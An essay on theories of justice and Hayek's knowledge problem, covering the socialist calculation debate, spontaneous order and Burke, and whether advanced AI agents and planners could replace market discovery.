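The economist Amartya Sen went further and argued in *What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?* (2006, reprinted in Goodin and Pettit's *Contemporary Political Philosophy*, 2019) that people can compare societies without an ideal. His main target was the philosopher John Rawls, who began by asking what a perfectly just society would be. Sen held that answering this question would not be enough to rank imperfect societies. They fall short in different ways, some in liberty and others in the distribution of income, and a description of perfection does not show how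 to weigh one shortfall against another. Similarly, deciding that the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world does not settle whether a Van Gogh is better than a Gauguin.

An ideal is also unnecessary for comparing societies. People can compare the heights of Kanchenjunga and Mont Blanc without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. They could see that abolishing slavery made a society more just, although it left the society far from perfect. Such comparisons don't require a complete ranking either. Sen thought people could agree that famine in a rich world is unjust without settling whether a top tax rate of 45 per cent is more just than one of 46.

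In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), the philosopher A. John Simmons replied that a climber who always takes the higher of two nearby points may be walking away from the highest mountain, so reformers who want eventually to reach perfect justice need to know where it is. The three reforms partly support this, since nobody would introduce contract courts and then private firms, while the score fell from 50 to 48 to 46, without a reason to expect something much better afterwards.

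That route, however, is justified by the belief that the society at the end would score 90 and the present one scores 50, whether or not some other society would score 95. Simmons has shown that reformers sometimes need a distant destination, but it doesn't have to be an ideal. In *Just and Juster*, Estlund (2016) similarly notes that a theory that only places the alternatives on a line from less to more just would be enough to pursue greater "expected justice". The ideal would matter if settling at 90 prevented a society from later reaching 95. A reformer who suspects this has a reason to look further ahead, into the region where Gaus thinks people know least.

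Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) raises a harder case against Sen, in which a country can become more just in the long run only by sacrificing one generation for later ones. The post argues that deciding such cases requires an account of perfect justice. But Sen could compare whole histories as he compares societies. For example, one history might stay at 50 for a century, while another spends twenty years at 48 and 46 and the remaining eighty at 90. Whether it is fair to sacrifice the people of those twenty years for everyone who comes after them is a serious question, but a description of the perfect society, in which nobody has to make such a sacrifice, is unlikely to answer it.

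## Dispersed knowledge and spontaneous order

A government that has decided what kind of society to aim for still has to decide every day what its farms and factories should make and which resources they should use. In 1920, economists began arguing about whether it could do this without markets, a dispute now called the socialist calculation debate. Hayek's main objection to central planning came out of that debate, and he later extended it from the economy to law and morals.

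### Prices for machines

The Viennese economist Ludwig von Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, imagined a state that owns all the means of production, such as land, machines and raw materials, but whose citizens can still trade finished goods. If they regularly swap one cigar for five cigarettes, the planners can see how much people value each. But nobody can buy or sell a blast furnace when the state owns them all, so blast furnaces have no price.

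Mises thought this would leave the planners unable to choose between methods of production. They may know that they prefer 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 500 of oil and still not know the most economical way to produce the wine. His main example is a proposed railway, which would make some goods cheaper to transport but would take labour, iron, coal and machines to build. In a market economy, the builders can compare the savings with the expenses in money. Without prices, the planners have only quantities in different units, such as tons of coal and hours of work, and no way to add them up or compare them.

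Engineers may not see the difficulty, because they often have a single aim. Hayek's 1935 essay *Nature and History of the Problem* gives the example of a military engineer who must build a bridge as fast as possible with a given number of men. The railway's planners also have to consider what else the men and the iron could be doing.

Some Marxists proposed labour time as the common unit. Mises replied with an example of two goods that each take ten hours of labour in total. One needs eight hours of direct work and two units of a raw material that takes an hour per unit to produce. The other needs nine hours of direct work and one unit of the material. The two goods have the same value in labour time, although the first uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce.

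Mises concluded that socialism would abolish rational economic life, which overstates what he had shown. He conceded that an unchanging economy could keep to the pattern it had inherited from the market, and that planners in a changing one could still make vague estimates. His argument shows that planners would waste resources without being able to tell how much, but not that they could produce nothing useful.

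### Lange's planning board

Other economists had already described the best allocation of resources under socialism as the solution to a large system of equations. Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations in practice. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in 1936 and 1937 that nobody had to. Friedman, in *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy*, outlines the model, which economists also associate with Lerner. It works as follows:

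1. Households choose their jobs and spend their incomes freely.
2. A planning board announces a price for every machine and material.
3. Managers of state firms treat these prices as fixed. They use the cheapest method and expand until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for.
4. The board raises the price of anything in short supply, lowers the price of anything left over, and repeats the process.

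Suppose that at a price of P, firms want 100 − P tons of steel and the mills offer P tons, so supply meets demand at a price of 50. The board starts at 20, sees a shortage of 60 tons, and raises the price by a quarter of that number, to 35. The next price is 42.5, and the distance from 50 halves each time. But if the board raises the price by 1.1 times the shortage, the price jumps to 86, falls to 6.8, and then swings more and more widely.

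In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange acknowledged that his original proposal had assumed the process would settle down. He argued that real markets also oscillate, whereas a computer could run through the trials without disturbing anyone's business. He now answered Hayek and Robbins with "so what's the trouble?", since a computer would solve the equations in less than a second. He still expected some economic problems to be too complex for any computer, and he kept the market for consumer goods.

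Hayek had already given other reasons for doubting the scheme in a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order*. He pointed out that the board could change a price only after managers had reported a shortage and officials had checked the reports. It would also have to set one price for a whole class of goods, ignoring differences of quality, place and time. If one town suddenly ran short of bricks, nobody would have a reason to pay extra to rush some there, because the official price would not yet have changed.

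Hayek also objected that Lange's rule telling managers to produce at the lowest cost assumes they already know what that cost is. In a competitive market, an outsider who thinks of a cheaper method can try it at his own risk and undercut existing firms. Under Lange's board, he must first persuade officials that the method is cheaper, before anyone has tried it. The board must also judge whether each manager could have done better, so managers will prefer decisions they can defend to decisions that turn out well. Lange could have dealt with some of the delays by letting managers vary prices locally. But if he had also let newcomers set their own prices and keep the gains, the board would have had little left to do.

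For decades many economists thought that Lange had won the debate. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, contrast this older account with the economist Don Lavoie's from 1985. According to Lavoie, the two sides were addressing different questions. Lange was explaining how socialism could balance supply and demand, while Mises and Hayek were asking how it could cope with constant change. The Soviet collapse helped spread Lavoie's account. Boettke, Candela and Truitt, in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, quote the American socialist Robert Heilbroner, who wrote in 1990 that "Mises was right". They add that several scholars have reopened the question since 2010, partly because of advances in computing.

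### What users of tin need to know

In his 1945 essay, Hayek explained how a market adjusts to change. Suppose tin has become scarcer because a mine somewhere in the world has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Users should now consume less tin, and those who can most easily do without it should cut back most.

Suppose four firms each buy one ton of tin a month at £100. A flood at a mine cuts the monthly supply from four tons to two. Each firm knows how much it would cost to manage without its ton, and as the firms compete for the remaining tin, the price rises to £130.

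| Firm | Cost of managing without tin | Response at £130 |
|---|---|---|
| Pewter workshop | £105 | Stops buying |
| Cannery | £115 | Switches to glass jars |
| Bronze foundry | £150 | Keeps buying |
| Solder maker | £400 | Keeps buying |

The two firms that stop buying bear a cost of £220 between them, the lowest possible cost of saving two tons. If a government had halved everyone's supply, the cost would have been £385, assuming that doing without half a ton costs a firm half as much as doing without a whole one. A planning board could have matched the market's result, but only by learning all four figures and learning them again whenever one changed. In the market, each firm needs to know only its own figure and the price. The cannery need not know about the flood or that the solder maker exists. Its orders for jars will push up the price of glass, and users of glass will then adjust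 in the same way.

Hayek thought it "very significant" that the users need not know why tin has become scarce. The cannery can decide how much tin to buy this month without knowing the reason, but it needs to know more to decide whether to buy machinery for filling glass jars. The machinery is worth buying only if tin will stay expensive, which depends on whether the mine will reopen in a week or never. Hayek had made a similar point against Lange in 1940, when he argued that a firm's costs depend on how well it foresees future prices. Traders who buy tin for later delivery do some of this forecasting for everyone else, but they have to find out how long the mine is likely to stay closed.

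### Four claims about knowledge

Hayek argues that planners would have too much data to process, that the data would change too fast, that some of the knowledge they need is tacit, and that some of it does not exist until competition produces it. His critics often answer one of these four claims as if it were the whole argument.

Faster computers do answer the objection that planning involves too much data. In a 1990 foreword to Mises's essay, the former Soviet economist Yuri Maltsev wrote that the Soviet government set 22 million prices. He also repeated another Soviet economist's joke that, even with computers, planners would need 30,000 years to draw up one complete and consistent annual plan. The arithmetic is now much easier. If an economy has ten million products and each uses a hundred others directly, its table of inputs has a billion entries. An ordinary laptop can go through that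 table in seconds, and repeated passes show how much of each product is needed to make a given list of final goods. Choosing the best of many possible production methods is harder, but better computers help with that too.

Faster calculation solves only part of the problem of rapid change. If managers take ten days to report, officials take five to calculate new prices and the post takes one to deliver them, a computer that calculates instantly reduces the delay from sixteen days to eleven. Barcode scanners and networks can shorten the remaining delay. However, some managers gain by exaggerating their needs, so someone must still check their reports, and a computer can check them only against other records.

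Tacit knowledge poses a different problem, because nobody can enter it into a computer. In his 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek described skills that people could not recite in detail or report to a government agency, including the ability to notice opportunities. A purchasing manager, for example, may sense that a supplier is in trouble without being able to say why. A faster computer would not help, although a machine that learned from watching people at work, as some AI systems do, might pick up part of what they cannot explain. But Hayek's best-known examples from 1945, such as a half-empty cargo ship or an idle machine, do not involve tacit knowledge. The owner could report the spare capacity in a minute, but would need a reason to do so, and someone would have to act on the report in time.

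Hayek's lecture was mainly about knowledge that nobody has yet. He defined competition as a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or at least unused. Just as we hold races because we do not know who will win, firms find out which goods people want and how cheaply someone can make them by trying to outdo one another. Hayek accepted that an economy could produce more if all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire were in one computer, but he denied that anyone could put it there. Faster computers would not change that. A planner could pay for many experiments, as governments do in science, but would have to decide which outsiders with odd ideas deserve a chance.

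This is Hayek's deepest claim and the hardest to test. He admitted that where competition is useful, nobody can check how many of the available discoveries it has produced, because nobody knows what they are. We can only compare societies. East Germans waited ten years or more for a Trabant, a car last majorly redesigned in 1964, while West German manufacturers kept bringing out new models. But East Germany also had one-party rule and had paid heavy reparations to the Soviet Union, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of competition. The economist Ulrich Witt reappraises Hayek's case for free markets in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013). One reason to accept the word "ambiguous" is that firms also discover new ways to mislead customers and avoid taxes.

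### Soviet targets

Soviet chandeliers grew dangerously heavy because planners rewarded factories for using more material. The people who made them surely knew that lighter ones would be better, but the planners needed a figure they could check from Moscow, and weight was easy to measure. Counting chandeliers instead would have rewarded factories for making tiny ones. Hayek had noted in 1945 that statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter to a particular decision, and managers exploited those differences.

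Alexander reports that Khrushchev's remedy was to introduce prices, but planners were to set them. Maltsev describes another scheme, in which planners fixed a factory's profit as a percentage of its costs, so managers could earn more by spending more. Even the secret police had a yearly plan for how many people to arrest and which prisons to send them to. More computing power would not have solved any of these problems. In a shop, a customer can reject a heavy chandelier without defining a good one, and the factory loses the sale.

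Soviet planning sometimes succeeded. In 1957, the year of Khrushchev's complaint, the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite. Planners did best where, like Hayek's bridge-builder, they had one overriding purpose and did not much care what else the resources could have produced. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Socialist planning after the collapse of the Soviet Union*, argue that the Soviet system had shortcomings specific to it and that other kinds of planning might still work. Their argument is fair, since the Soviet Union never used Lange's method and had poor computers. But a new kind of planning would also need a way to measure success, and managers would have the same reasons to exploit it.

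### Computers, large firms and missing prices

Cockshott and Cottrell (1997), in *Information and Economics*, reply to Hayek's 1945 essay point by point. They reject his view that economic knowledge exists in people's heads. They argue that firms make most economic decisions and rely on ledgers, contracts and stock records, which a planner could collect. Planning would require "no special telepathic powers", they write, because citizens would vote on matters such as the level of health spending, and planners would use sales figures to decide which consumer goods to produce.

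Cockshott and Cottrell's reply works well against the example of the idle machine, and it shows that Hayek was wrong to treat nearly all local knowledge as beyond a planner's reach. It works less well against his 1968 lecture, because sales figures show which available goods people prefer, but not what they would have bought if somebody had thought of making it. The article also says little about incentives, and the Soviet targets show how much the quality of the records depends on incentives.

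Large companies seem to offer another reply to Hayek. Walmart employs about two million people and moves goods from warehouse to shop on managers' orders, without an internal market. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that such firms exist because finding suppliers and negotiating contracts is costly, so giving orders is sometimes cheaper. Mises had already considered the comparison with socialism in 1920, and answered that a firm's departments can keep meaningful accounts only because the market outside supplies prices for what they use. A large firm also has rivals, and if it plans badly enough it will shrink or go bankrupt. Walmart is therefore good evidence that planners can handle a great deal of data, but not that they could do without markets.

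Market prices also omit some costs. If a smelter poisons a river, the price of tin will not include the damage to people downstream, and buyers who respond sensibly to that price will buy too much. Mises recognized the general problem, writing that someone calculating the profits of a waterworks cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil. He thought this did little harm because people can weigh beauty against money directly, but the owner of the waterworks has no financial reason to do so unless tourists stop coming. Prices also reflect what people are able to pay, so a rich collector of pewter may outbid a poor country's hospital for tin.

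Hayek himself mentioned factory smoke in *The Road to Serfdom* as a harm that prices do not reflect. If a government taxes the smoke from tin production, the price of tin will reflect the harm, even for buyers who know nothing about it. Officials must estimate the damage to set the tax, which is difficult but far easier than deciding how every firm should use tin. The knowledge problem is therefore a weak argument against correcting particular prices, though it is a strong one against replacing the whole price system.

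### Law, money and morals

Hayek thought prices were one example of a more general pattern. In 1945 he wrote that people constantly rely on words, symbols and rules they do not understand, and so benefit from knowledge they do not individually possess. In his 1968 lecture he distinguished a spontaneous order from an organization. The members of an organization serve a single ranking of aims and can use only what its managers know. In a spontaneous order, people follow common rules while pursuing their own aims, and each can use their own knowledge.

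Hayek developed the idea of spontaneous order in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, published in three volumes between 1973 and 1979. Money probably began when traders accepted goods such as silver because these goods were easy to pass on, and each new trader who accepted silver made it easier to pass on. Judges built up much of English common law by settling one dispute at a time, trying to protect people's reasonable expectations. Nobody designed the resulting body of rules, which reflects far more disputes than any legislator could imagine.

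In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), which his editor may have partly written, Hayek gave a similar account of morals. Groups that happened to respect property and keep promises could trade with strangers, so they grew faster, and others joined or copied them. People followed these rules without knowing what the rules did for them. The conceit of the title is the belief that people can design better rules to replace them. Edmund Burke had defended inherited institutions on similar grounds two centuries earlier.

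This argument is weaker than the one about prices. A firm that makes unwanted goods may lose money within weeks, and thousands of firms are trying alternatives at the same time. Customs change over generations, and a society may have only a few neighbours to compare itself with. It may also outgrow its neighbours because of its climate or its army, in which case its bad customs will spread along with its good ones. Even where selection works, it favours rules that help a group to grow, which are not always good for the people in it. Hayek accepted this, and denied that a tradition's survival proves it good, any more than the survival of cockroaches proves them good.

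### Foot-binding and the model constitution

Foot-binding lasted in China for about a thousand years. Mothers bound young girls' feet tightly enough to break the bones, which left many women in pain and hardly able to walk. In 1996 the political scientist Gerry Mackie explained why the custom lasted by pointing to the marriage market. Respectable families expected a bride to have bound feet, so parents who spared their daughter risked leaving her unmarried. Each family therefore had a reason to continue, even if all of them would have preferred to stop. In the language of fitness landscapes, the custom was a local optimum for each family. An emperor banned it in the 1660s, but the ban failed within a few years.

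From the late nineteenth century, reformers persuaded families to pledge jointly not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Girls with natural feet could then expect to find husbands. In Dingxian, a rural county south of Beijing, nearly all women born before 1890 had bound feet, and almost none born after 1919 did. Some scholars give more weight to economic change than to the pledges, because binding had kept girls at home spinning and weaving, and factory cloth made that work less valuable. On either account, the custom's long survival was not evidence that it served the girls well.

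Hayek could accept most of this. He thought that people could criticize one inherited rule by appealing to others, and Chinese reformers could appeal to parents' ordinary duty to care for their children. He also admitted that judge-made law can develop in a bad direction that only legislation can correct. The pledge was a modest piece of design, which families could join voluntarily and which changed one custom. But once Hayek allows such corrections, the fact that a rule evolved cannot settle whether to keep it. Its age is a reason to find out what it does before abolishing it, but a weaker one when the harm is plain and the people who suffer it had no say.

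In the last volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek designed a constitution with two assemblies, one to run the government and the other to make general laws. People would vote for the second assembly only once, in the year they turned 45, and would choose its members from among others of the same age. Members would serve for fifteen years and could not stand again, so they would have little reason to please a party. A court would settle disputes over which assembly had authority.

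Hayek saw no contradiction, because the constitution would set general rules and leave people to decide what to do under them. He offered it mainly as a guide for new states, and said that countries with a firmly established constitutional tradition should not adopt it. Still, nobody had tried an assembly of this kind, and its effects would depend on habits and loyalties that Hayek could not know in advance. His reasons for distrusting designers are also reasons to try such an assembly first in a single city or province.

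## Whether advanced AI could overcome the knowledge problem

A faster computer lets a planner process more data, but it can't supply tacit knowledge or discoveries that nobody has made yet. Advanced AI might do more, because it can learn skills from examples and run its own experiments. If so, it would matter to large companies as well as governments. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) reads Hayek's 1945 essay as a case for decentralization in general, and a company's head office may know as little about its branches as a ministry knows about its factories.

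In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI able to do all human cognitive work would favour central control. They start from a model of a single firm.

### A headquarters and its managers

The firm has a headquarters and several local managers, like a café chain's central office and the people who run its cafés. Either side can own the cafés. Each manager decides how much effort to put into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and the headquarters makes its own investments. No contract can specify this effort, so people make it only if they expect to keep some of the gain.

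How much managers keep depends on their bargaining position. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the profits by the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that gives each party the average of what it would add to the business across every order in which the parties could join. In half of these orders, a manager joins before the headquarters and adds only what she could earn alone, which is nothing unless she owns her café. Owning it therefore gives her a larger share of whatever her effort produces.

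If the manager cannot pass on her knowledge of the neighbourhood, and the café is worthless without it, owning the café gives the headquarters no extra bargaining power, because it still needs her. Taking the café away from her weakens her reason to learn about her customers without strengthening the headquarters' incentives, so the business as a whole does better if she owns it. This is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's version of Hayek's argument for leaving decisions to the person on the spot, though their model is about who has a reason to acquire knowledge, while Hayek was mainly concerned with who can use it.

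The result changes if AI can turn the manager's knowledge into something the headquarters can copy, because the headquarters can then own both the cafés and the knowledge needed to run them. It can also gain by running them together, for instance by sending ingredients from a quiet café to a busy one. As examples of knowledge becoming easier to copy or centralize, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to systems that learn from transcripts how skilled employees work, and to Walmart's analysts, who used sales data to spot surplus stock that once only a local shopkeeper would have noticed.

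Whether this gain is worth the loss of local incentives depends on four quantities. N is the number of cafés, and K is the number that the headquarters can process. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on effort. Local autonomy, a, is the share of that return, before any coordination gain, that a manager could get without the headquarters. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is better whenever

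λ > (N/K) × (1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1))

The first factor appears because only K of the N cafés benefit from coordination. The second reflects the incentive that managers lose when they can no longer leave and take their cafés with them. With ten cafés and a local autonomy of 0.2, the second factor is about 1.24. A headquarters that can process five cafés then needs a coordination gain above 2.49, while one that can process all ten needs a gain above only 1.24.

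The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may be better even below the threshold. The model also compares owning every café with owning none, but a headquarters that can process only five could buy only five. By the same arithmetic, this would be worthwhile once the gain exceeded 1.24. Limited capacity is therefore a reason to keep firms small, but not to avoid central control within them.

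AI could also make the economy harder to plan. A post hosted by the University at Buffalo points out that a planning AI would have to model other AIs, which would also be making economic decisions. In the model's terms, AI may raise N as well as K, and if both double, the threshold hardly changes.

### Evidence from shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's best evidence comes from retail chains. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples, based on forecasts of customer traffic. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said a store manager's job was to carry out the plan, "not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock and how much.

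Over the same decades, the share of American retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. The four largest retailers' share of the market rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

The company histories are stronger evidence than the market shares because they show decisions moving from the store to the centre. Market shares can't show this, since a chain can win customers from small shops while giving its own managers more freedom. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies linking concentration to spending on information technology, but add that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. All of this also happened in firms that still bought and sold in a market.

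Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that work against centralization. People still read faces better than machines do and cope better with rare cases for which there is little data. A rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth. AI agents, like people, cannot write contracts that cover every contingency, so some may need the authority to act when something unforeseen happens. Competition and privacy laws can limit what one company controls, and people may want a human judge even if a machine would decide just as well.

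They expect the technical limits to matter less as AI improves, and conclude that the economy will become much more centralized. But they allow that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods, when people must react quickly to local information. The arrival of AGI would probably be such a period, so central control might be least suitable when AI first makes it possible.

### Knowledge that moves outward

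In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the paper, Avi Goldfarb replies that AI can also carry knowledge from headquarters to local owners. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge is about marketing and supply chains and is held at headquarters, while the local routine is often in the franchise manual. With advanced AI, the owner of a franchised café could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large chain does, and might decide to leave the chain.

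Brynjolfsson and Hitzig briefly considered this possibility and answered that the centre would still have the advantage where coordination matters a great deal. Goldfarb doubts that coordination requires a single owner. Online platforms such as Shopify and Amazon's marketplace provide payments, logistics and data analysis to millions of small sellers, who still make their own business decisions. In the model, by contrast, a headquarters bargaining with one manager can coordinate several cafés only if it owns them. If platforms can provide most of the coordination gain without owning the shops, the formula exaggerates the case for central ownership. The platforms still keep some central power, since they set fees and decide whose products appear first in search results.

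Goldfarb also expects AI to spread widely. By late 2024, 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, a faster early uptake than computers or the internet had. He doesn't assume this will benefit everyone, because cheap access also helps people who want to launch cyberattacks or spread misinformation.

In a footnote, Goldfarb admits to "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of the firm. It is indeed a large leap, because the model takes the value of a café's output as given. In a real chain, that value depends on market prices outside the chain, as Mises said of any firm's departments. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore give good reasons to think that AI could make firms larger, but not that a firm could absorb the whole economy and there would still be a way to tell what anything was worth.

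### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Other critics argue that AI cannot gather the most important economic knowledge because people create it only by trading. In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, the economist Heng-Fu Zou accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, but argues that predicting is different from discovering and that simulated prices differ from those that emerge when people risk their own property. In *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, Sinclair Davidson (2024) classes AI as outside the market and draws on the economist Lynne Kiesling's view that some knowledge exists only in the context of a market and that nothing outside the market can replicate it.

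*AI won't fix central planning*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists, illustrates the argument with the Walkman. Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched it in 1979 over the objections of the rest of the company. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. People came to want one partly because it existed, so data about what they wanted before could not have revealed the demand.

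This example supports a weaker conclusion than the essay draws. Morita had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach, and an AI might notice the same thing and suggest a smaller player. Neither could be sure it would sell without trying to sell it, but a planner could also run that trial by putting a few thousand in one city's shops. Morita overruled his colleagues, much as a planner might. The market's contribution was that Sony stood to lose its own money if he was wrong, and that a rival company could have tried the idea if his colleagues had talked him out of it. Discovery of this kind requires real trials and many participants who are free to start them, but it doesn't follow that those participants have to be human.

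The essay argues that even an AI that learns from experience and has something like a personal stake in the outcome would judge success by a reward someone else had chosen, and could not recognize when that reward left out something important. This is a serious problem, but people face it too. Soviet factory managers pursued targets that others had chosen, and bank managers often work for bonuses that leave out things that matter.

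The essay's other, more practical defence is that an entrepreneur who bets wrong loses some capital, whereas a society that dismantles its price system may be unable to rebuild it. That is a good reason not to abolish markets based on a forecast about AI, but it does not count against more limited planning. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute essay makes a similar point, agreeing that AI will not produce a totally planned economy but noting that society could still become far more centralized than it is now.

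### AI agents that trade

Davidson's reply depends on AI staying outside the market, but AI agents have already entered it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents negotiated on behalf of the company's employees over their real belongings, which the employees then met to swap. Claude had first interviewed each owner about items, asking prices and negotiating style. In this case AI took part in the exchange, but people supplied the knowledge of what the goods were worth to them.

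Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, went further and let AI agents discover methods by competing. All the agents used the same language model with different instructions. Their economy works as follows:

1. The agents that judge themselves suited to the next step of a task bid for the right to take it.
2. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it.
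3. An agent whose action earns a reward from the task keeps it, so an agent can profit either by finishing a task or by leaving it in a state that others will pay to take over.
4. Agents that go bankrupt leave, and new agents with altered instructions replace them. Rich agents also produce modified copies of themselves.

Each newcomer bids slightly more than its rivals the first time it could act, so every new idea in this economy gets at least one trial, and nobody has to be persuaded. Hayek had objected that under Lange's planning board an outsider would have to persuade officials first.

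On a set of mathematics problems, the agents' accuracy rose from 15.9 per cent to 57 per cent in the best run, but the average run reached 43.9 per cent. The same language model scored 51.9 per cent when it solved each problem alone, so competition did not reliably beat the single agent on this test. The experiment does show that AI agents can find better methods through prices and bankruptcy, without a human entrepreneur. But the researchers fixed the reward in advance, and a mathematics problem has a correct answer, whereas Sony had no correct answer to check against when it developed the Walkman.

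AI agents do not automatically make good traders either. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with AI agents in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each knew only their own limit price, and the price that would balance supply and demand was $2.00. Smith's human traders were averaging $2.03 by the fifth round, with little variation. The best group of AI agents, which ran on the smallest of the three models tested, averaged $2.13, with about three times as much variation, and achieved 91 per cent of the possible gains from trade. Agents using a larger model from the same company never averaged more than 67 per cent of the possible gains in any round, because they kept improving their offers by a cent instead of closing a deal.

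Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether trading could combine what different agents knew. Three AI traders bet on a yes-or-no question after receiving private clues that together settled it. In the two easier versions, the typical market price gave the right answer a probability of almost 1. In the hardest version the probability was 0.5, no better than chance. Newer models did better on everything except the hardest version, which required several steps of reasoning about what the others knew. People in similar experiments rarely manage more than two such steps, so human traders share this weakness. Both experiments used models from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since.

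If AI agents eventually trade and experiment better than people do, Kiesling's claim could still be true, because the knowledge would still come from exchange. But the claim would no longer show that AI can't produce that knowledge. The agents would, however, have built a market rather than a central plan. A planner who owned all the agents could decide which experiments to fund and which failing ones to rescue, but the more often the planner intervened, the more the results would depend on the planner's own guesses about what was worth trying. The planner could avoid this by promising every newcomer a trial and letting failures go bankrupt, but would then give up control over what the economy produced. Decentralization may therefore remain necessary for discovery even if AI makes human entrepreneurs unnecessary.

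### A planner that won every test

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, June 2026) seems to favour planning much more strongly. It compared a planner with a market in a simulated economy of 150 sectors. The planner estimated demand from imperfect figures, worked out how much each sector had to produce to supply the others, and gave priority to essential goods. In the market, 140 firms adjusted their output to expected profits over ten rounds, while prices rose for anything in short supply. A scoring program combined eleven kinds of failure, including unmet demand, inequality and corruption, into a single loss. Over ten simulated worlds, the planner's average loss was 0.10 and the market's was 0.31. The planner also did better than the market in all of another hundred worlds.

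Fernández Salguero nevertheless denies that this shows planning is superior, because the rules favoured the planner. The program gave the planner a complete table of what each sector needed from every other sector, which the market's firms did not have, and local information that Hayek thought no centre could collect. It also assigned firms to sectors at random and never let them move. In a representative world, 61 of the 150 sectors (40.7 per cent) had no firm, and none could enter however high the price rose. Scattering 140 firms at random over 150 sectors leaves about 59 sectors empty on average, so running more worlds could not remove the bias.

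The program also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, and it gave the market no rule for protecting essential supplies. It did help the market by letting firms produce goods without buying materials. Fernández Salguero wants a new version in which both sides use the same production technology, firms can enter new sectors, and planners and firms can both search for new methods. The last change matters most for Hayek's argument. Nobody can invent a product in the present version, so even a fair contest would test only how well each side allocates known goods.

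### Running an economy and choosing its purpose

The scoring program also needed weights for how much each of the eleven failures mattered. Fernández Salguero tried 25 sets of weights, drawn largely at random, and the planner won under all of them. The choice of weights therefore made no difference to the ranking, but in a closer contest it would. Suppose one economy leaves 10 per cent of essential needs unmet and censors its critics, while another leaves 20 per cent unmet and censors nobody. A perfect forecast of life in both would not show which is better. Fernández Salguero points out that in a weighted sum, enough extra output can make up for any violation of rights, and suggests treating some rights as limits that no economy may cross. Whether to do so is a moral question that more computing power does not settle.

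Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a statement of the AI company's aims, draws a similar line between what AI can do and what it should do. The company notes that AI has advanced quickly without human help in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and the rules are fully known. A shopkeeper's goals are more complex and change with experience. The company sells tools for customizing AI, so it has a commercial reason to stress how much customers differ. But the distinction holds even if AI learns to run a shop better than any shopkeeper, because someone still has to decide whether the shop should earn as much as possible or stay open late for the neighbourhood.

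Markets do not settle such questions either, since a society can use taxes and public spending to direct the same market towards very different ends. Someone designing an ideal society might therefore hand the economy to an excellent AI planner and still not know what goals to give it. The AI could help by interviewing millions of people about the society they want, as Claude interviewed Anthropic's employees about their second-hand goods. Their answers would conflict, and some people, like those who came to want a Walkman, would want something different once they had lived with the result.

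## Tradition, practical knowledge and state planning

Hayek's respect for inherited customs is part of an older conservative argument that covers churches, courts and families as well as markets. Its best-known statement is *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, by the Irish-born politician Edmund Burke. *Burke and the French Revolution I* (Canavan, 1999) notes that the book came out on 1 November 1790 and provoked many replies. By the time it was published, the National Assembly in Paris had abolished noble titles, taken over the Church's land and replaced the old provinces with 83 departments of roughly equal size.

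### Burke's argument from age

Burke's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People in every generation run into problems with their institutions and adjust them.
2. Much of what they learn survives only as habits and procedures, because nobody writes down the reasons.
3. One person's reasoning draws on a single lifetime, which is very little beside the experience of many generations.
4. So a reformer who cannot see what an old institution is for has only weak evidence that it is useless.
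5. Reformers should therefore have to show that a change will do good before anyone else has to defend the institution.

Burke thought each person's private stock of reason was small, so people would do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". He wanted anyone who pulled down a long-serving institution to act with "infinite caution". He still supported some political change. He approved of the English revolution of 1688, which replaced the king but kept the monarchy, and he took the side of the American colonists. He objected to the French revolutionaries' habit of reasoning from the rights of man. Burke wrote that the right mixture of liberty and restraint varies with circumstances, so people cannot settle it "upon any abstract rule".

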